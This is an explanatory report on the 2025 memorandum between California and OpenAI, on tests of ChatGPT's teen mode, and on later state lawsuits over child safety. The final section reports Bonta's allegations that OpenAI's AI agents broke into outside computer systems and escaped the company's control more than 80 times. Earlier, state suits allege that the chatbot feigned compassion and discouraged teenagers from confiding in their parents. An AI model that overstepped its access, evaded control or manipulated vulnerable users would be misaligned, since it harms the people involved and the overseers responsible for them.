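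Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute then ran a much larger test, using more than 4,000 prompts in all, before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. In July and early August 2026, it tested ChatGPT on accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds. After the launch, it confirmed that its accounts had the new mode and ran the same prompts again. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute takes money from industry, including some of the companies whose products it tests, but says that it alone controls its findings.

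Some of the protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. It also told teenagers more often than before to talk to a trusted adult. But Fowler (2026), a member of the institute, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that it had become less likely to name a crisis service. On prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as calling for one, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its responses before the launch and 23% afterwards, and referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The comparison can't show that the teen mode caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT in the same weeks.

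OpenAI replied that, in its own much larger data, ChatGPT had shown hotline information to under-18 users more often during the period. That could be true without contradicting the institute, because the total would also rise if more teenagers were in distress or if OpenAI had identified more of its users as teenagers. The institute measured how often ChatGPT gave a hotline when a teenager needed one, and OpenAI did not address that rate.

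The results for parental alerts were worse. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and talked about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. None of these accounts triggered an alert. Across all their tests, the testers received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history rather than the seriousness of a message, though four alerts are weak evidence.

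OpenAI objected that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes several hours. Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that several of the accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert. Even if the delay explains most of the result, a parent who links the accounts one evening out of sudden worry may get no alerts that night.

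The institute also tested age prediction. Over a week, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. Eventually they said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI's software never moved the accounts into the teen version. OpenAI answered that the software requires several signals by design and can take two weeks. The company has some reason to be cautious, since adults also write fiction and ask questions on a child's behalf. The test shows that a 13-year-old can spend a week in the adult version even if she states her age, though it ended too early to show whether the software would eventually have moved the accounts.

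Fowler called on OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, had already argued in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that teenagers who were shut out would go to a less safe chatbot. A ban would also depend on the age checks that failed in the institute's test. Unless those checks improved, a ban would remove teenagers who gave their real age, but those who lied about it could keep using the adult version.

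At the end of November 2026, OpenAI still offered ChatGPT to 13- to 17-year-olds and still did not require most users to prove their age. The company now says on its parental controls help page that alerts may not start until a few hours after parents link the accounts, and that the alerts "may not identify every concern".

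## What the restructuring agreements required, and what the states did next

On 27 October 2025, just over seven weeks after the September letter, Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) setting out the terms on which California would not object to the recapitalization. Jennings issued Delaware's Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the deal. Only one of the MOU's 28 numbered paragraphs, paragraph 12, mentions teenagers (California Department of Justice, 2025).

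### The promise on teenagers

In paragraph 12, OpenAI agreed that it "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. OpenAI had launched parental controls four weeks earlier, and because it only agreed to "continue" such measures, it could keep this promise without changing anything. The paragraph doesn't specify which measures OpenAI must take or how far they must reduce the risk.

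Bonta and Jennings had asked for more in September, calling for "adequate" safeguards and "immediate" remedial action. Paragraph 12 uses neither word. Other parts of the MOU do set deadlines. For example, the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and the PBC must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. But for teenagers, the MOU doesn't set a deadline, name any safety features or require any tests.

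It is hard to see what would break such a promise. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that ChatGPT had become less likely to name a crisis hotline after its teen mode launched. Bonta could not easily call that a breach, because OpenAI could point to the teen mode, age prediction and parental alerts as measures it was taking. He would have a much better case if OpenAI withdrew those protections without replacing them. The words "and others" extend the same minimal protection to adults like the man in Connecticut and his mother.

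Under paragraph 25, no other understanding about the MOU's subject matter, "oral or otherwise", binds the two sides. Any assurance that Altman or his colleagues gave Bonta at their September meeting is therefore probably unenforceable as part of the deal unless it is written into the MOU.

### Who decides about safety

The MOU's stronger terms concern who makes safety decisions and what they may consider. Under paragraph 8, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not shareholders' financial interests. This answers much of Garrison Lovely's objection in the spring that a PBC's directors must balance the mission against profit. OpenAI had to put the rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it governs the directors under corporate law as well as being a term of an agreement with a state.

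The rule excludes profit from the decision but doesn't specify how safe a product has to be. Under paragraph 8, a director could still sincerely conclude that a chatbot's benefits to humanity outweigh some serious failures, a tradeoff that Bonta and Jennings had rejected in September.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 deal with the Safety and Security Committee, which stays part of the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit and the PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and California must receive a copy. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the model stays below OpenAI's risk thresholds. This power could matter for teenagers because the thresholds in force in 2025 dealt with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a model could stay below all of them but still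 respond badly to a suicidal teenager.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. Most of the committee's powers already existed. Paragraph 9 refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and to "current practice", so California mainly kept the committee from losing power in the restructuring. The committee had been responsible for overseeing OpenAI's safety practices for almost seven months when Adam Raine died. Its authority can protect teenagers only if its members choose to use it to address harms like his.

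Bonta's office also gained access to the company. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet with it every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information" about its operations and its progress towards the mission. Bonta can ask about teen safety at these meetings without waiting for another transaction, but he cannot use them to order changes. OpenAI must also reimburse the office for certain outside experts to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, but the MOU provides no similar budget for testing ChatGPT.

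Disputes under the MOU go to San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction OpenAI accepted. That settled, for this agreement at least, the earlier question of whether a Delaware charity had to answer to California. The MOU has no end date and sets no penalty for a breach, and neither side can terminate it alone. A judge could easily enforce a precise duty, such as giving notice, but would find it much harder to decide whether OpenAI had done enough to protect teenagers.

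### Does "safety and security" cover a distressed teenager?

The MOU doesn't define "safety and security". The strong terms in paragraphs 8 to 11 protect a distressed teenager only if that phrase covers harm from a chatbot's replies.

OpenAI could argue that it doesn't. AI companies often use the phrase for large-scale dangers and the theft of models, and paragraph 10 refers to the "safety and security of AI", which sounds more like a property of the technology than of a conversation. Paragraph 12 might also help OpenAI, because courts generally try to read an agreement so that no clause is redundant, and a separate promise about teenagers looks unnecessary if the earlier paragraphs already protect them.

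The broader reading is more convincing. Paragraph 8 applies to safety issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", and ChatGPT is that enterprise's best-known product. The committee oversees how OpenAI deploys its models as well as how it develops them, and any harm a chatbot does to its users happens after deployment. This reading doesn't make paragraph 12 redundant, because paragraphs 8 to 11 concern who decides and on what grounds, while paragraph 12 commits OpenAI to keep acting. Bonta and Jennings had also just told the same board that a teenager's death showed OpenAI's safeguards had failed, and a California court can consider that kind of background when a term's meaning is unclear.

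The answer affects, for example, OpenAI's postponed plan to allow erotica for verified adults. Under the broader reading, the PBC's directors could not weigh expected revenue against the risk that minors would get past the age checks. Under the narrower one, they could treat the launch as an ordinary business decision, subject only to the vague promise in paragraph 12.

### What Delaware obtained

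Jennings made her decision conditional on eight commitments. None of them, as published by the Delaware Department of Justice, mentions children or teenagers. Most have close counterparts in the MOU. The nonprofit keeps control of the PBC, directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and the committee keeps its power to halt releases. Both states also require that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, not serve on the PBC's board.

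California obtained more ways to follow up, including the regular meetings and the agreed court. Delaware's notice requirement is broader in one respect, because OpenAI must tell Jennings in advance about "significant changes in corporate governance". Those would presumably include weakening the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety issues, which California's 21-day notice requirement doesn't expressly cover.

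Jennings had no specific promise from OpenAI about teenagers. The multistate letter she signed six weeks later was more precise, but it contained only requests. An attorney general could have enforced a request against an unwilling company only if a law already required the same action.

### Objections to the agreements

Bonta presented the MOU as a success. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets as intended, prioritized safety and stayed in California. In the fuller text carried by TipRanks, he added that his top priority would always be "protecting our kids". Jennings said the deal had taken "a long and intensive negotiation" and that OpenAI had accepted a structure that put safety and security first.

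Critics doubted that the nonprofit would control the company. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's $135 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Its control rests on special shares that let it appoint the public benefit corporation's directors, but many of the same people were due to sit on both boards. LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reported that Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, whose coalition EyesOnOpenAI had wanted OpenAI's assets moved to an independent charity, saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". She was particularly worried because the nonprofit has to watch for such a broad range of harms, including harm to children.

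Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told the same reporters that the safety committee needed more independence. The MOU provides some by keeping Kolter off the PBC's board, but it doesn't require the committee's other members to stay off. Members who sit on both boards would have to judge the PBC's releases as charity directors while also helping to run the PBC. Paragraph 8 forbids them to consider profit, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that they had.

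Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, was less hostile. He thought the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role", but said that its value would depend on who its members were and how active they were. His point applies especially to teenagers, since no clause specifies what the committee should do about them.

EyesOnOpenAI appealed to Bonta again in May 2026, after a jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit because he had filed it too late. According to The Sacramento Bee (2026), the coalition asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and whether the company had withheld details from his office. Bonta had agreed not to object to the recapitalization on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. Proof of such an omission would have given him an argument for reopening the deal, but the coalition's request was not evidence that OpenAI had left anything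 out.

### What the legislature did

On 13 October 2025, two weeks before the MOU, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Bonta had backed. Newsom argued that its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots.

On the same day he signed a narrower bill, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, one that includes referring at-risk users to crisis services. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

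SB 243 is more specific than paragraph 12, and the people it protects can enforce it themselves. But its extra duties towards minors depend on the company knowing a user's age, so a 16-year-old whom OpenAI's software misclassifies as an adult might not benefit from them. OpenAI could also dispute whether ChatGPT, a general assistant, is a "companion chatbot", though the law's definition includes systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time.

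### Other states investigate and sue

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company and Altman of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at great risk. In the complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleged that minors had become addicted to a tool that collected their data "with no parental oversight". By then OpenAI had offered parental controls for eight months, so the state would have to show that they were ineffective or that few families used them.

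On 12 June a group of states served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. It covered minors, health data, advertising, sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and cited age prediction and its parental tools (ABC News, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*, 2026).

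It is not clear whether Bonta or Jennings took part in the investigation. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reported that New York had served the subpoena, and Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) put the number of participants at 42. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details the next day but received no response. Even if 42 is right, California and Delaware could both have been among the states that did not take part.

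Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They relied on consumer protection law, much as the 44 attorneys general had in the August letter. The states alleged that OpenAI had misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to win vulnerable users' trust by feigning compassion. Arizona also alleged that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

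These suits could produce the specific changes the MOU lacks. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want judges to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. Meta had agreed to new child-safety measures that August in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. OpenAI answered that it already had age-specific protections. The Associated Press noted that the allegations might all predate ChatGPT for Teens. That could weaken the case for an order changing the current product, though it wouldn't excuse any earlier violation.

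Neither Bonta nor Jennings joined the October suits, but Jennings and other attorneys general asked for protections for children in the bankruptcy of another chatbot maker, Character.AI. The Delaware Department of Justice announced the request in *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026), the day after those states sued.

### California sues over a different danger

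In the autumn of 2026, Bonta and Jennings each subpoenaed OpenAI, but over cybersecurity rather than child safety. At the end of September, Bonta demanded information about incidents involving OpenAI's models (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Delaware had served its own subpoena by early November, a year after it cleared the restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

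On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, that some of these models broke into outside computer systems, and that the company has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times.

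Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which deals with dangers to the community. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also wants restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. A judge could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more than the penalties to a company of its size.

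OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards.

The complaint's caption cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, and its introduction mentions neither the MOU nor children. Bonta could sue this way because he had reserved all his rights when he signed the MOU. The two laws also let him seek penalties and broad court orders, while the MOU sets no penalty.

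Some of the allegations nevertheless bear on the MOU. Bonta's lawyers accuse OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, which paragraph 8 was supposed to prevent in board decisions. They also accuse the company of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", although it had agreed a year earlier to keep his office informed about its operations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If Bonta's account is right, the regular access the MOU gave him did not get him the information he needed, and he would have reason to doubt what OpenAI tells him about teenagers too.
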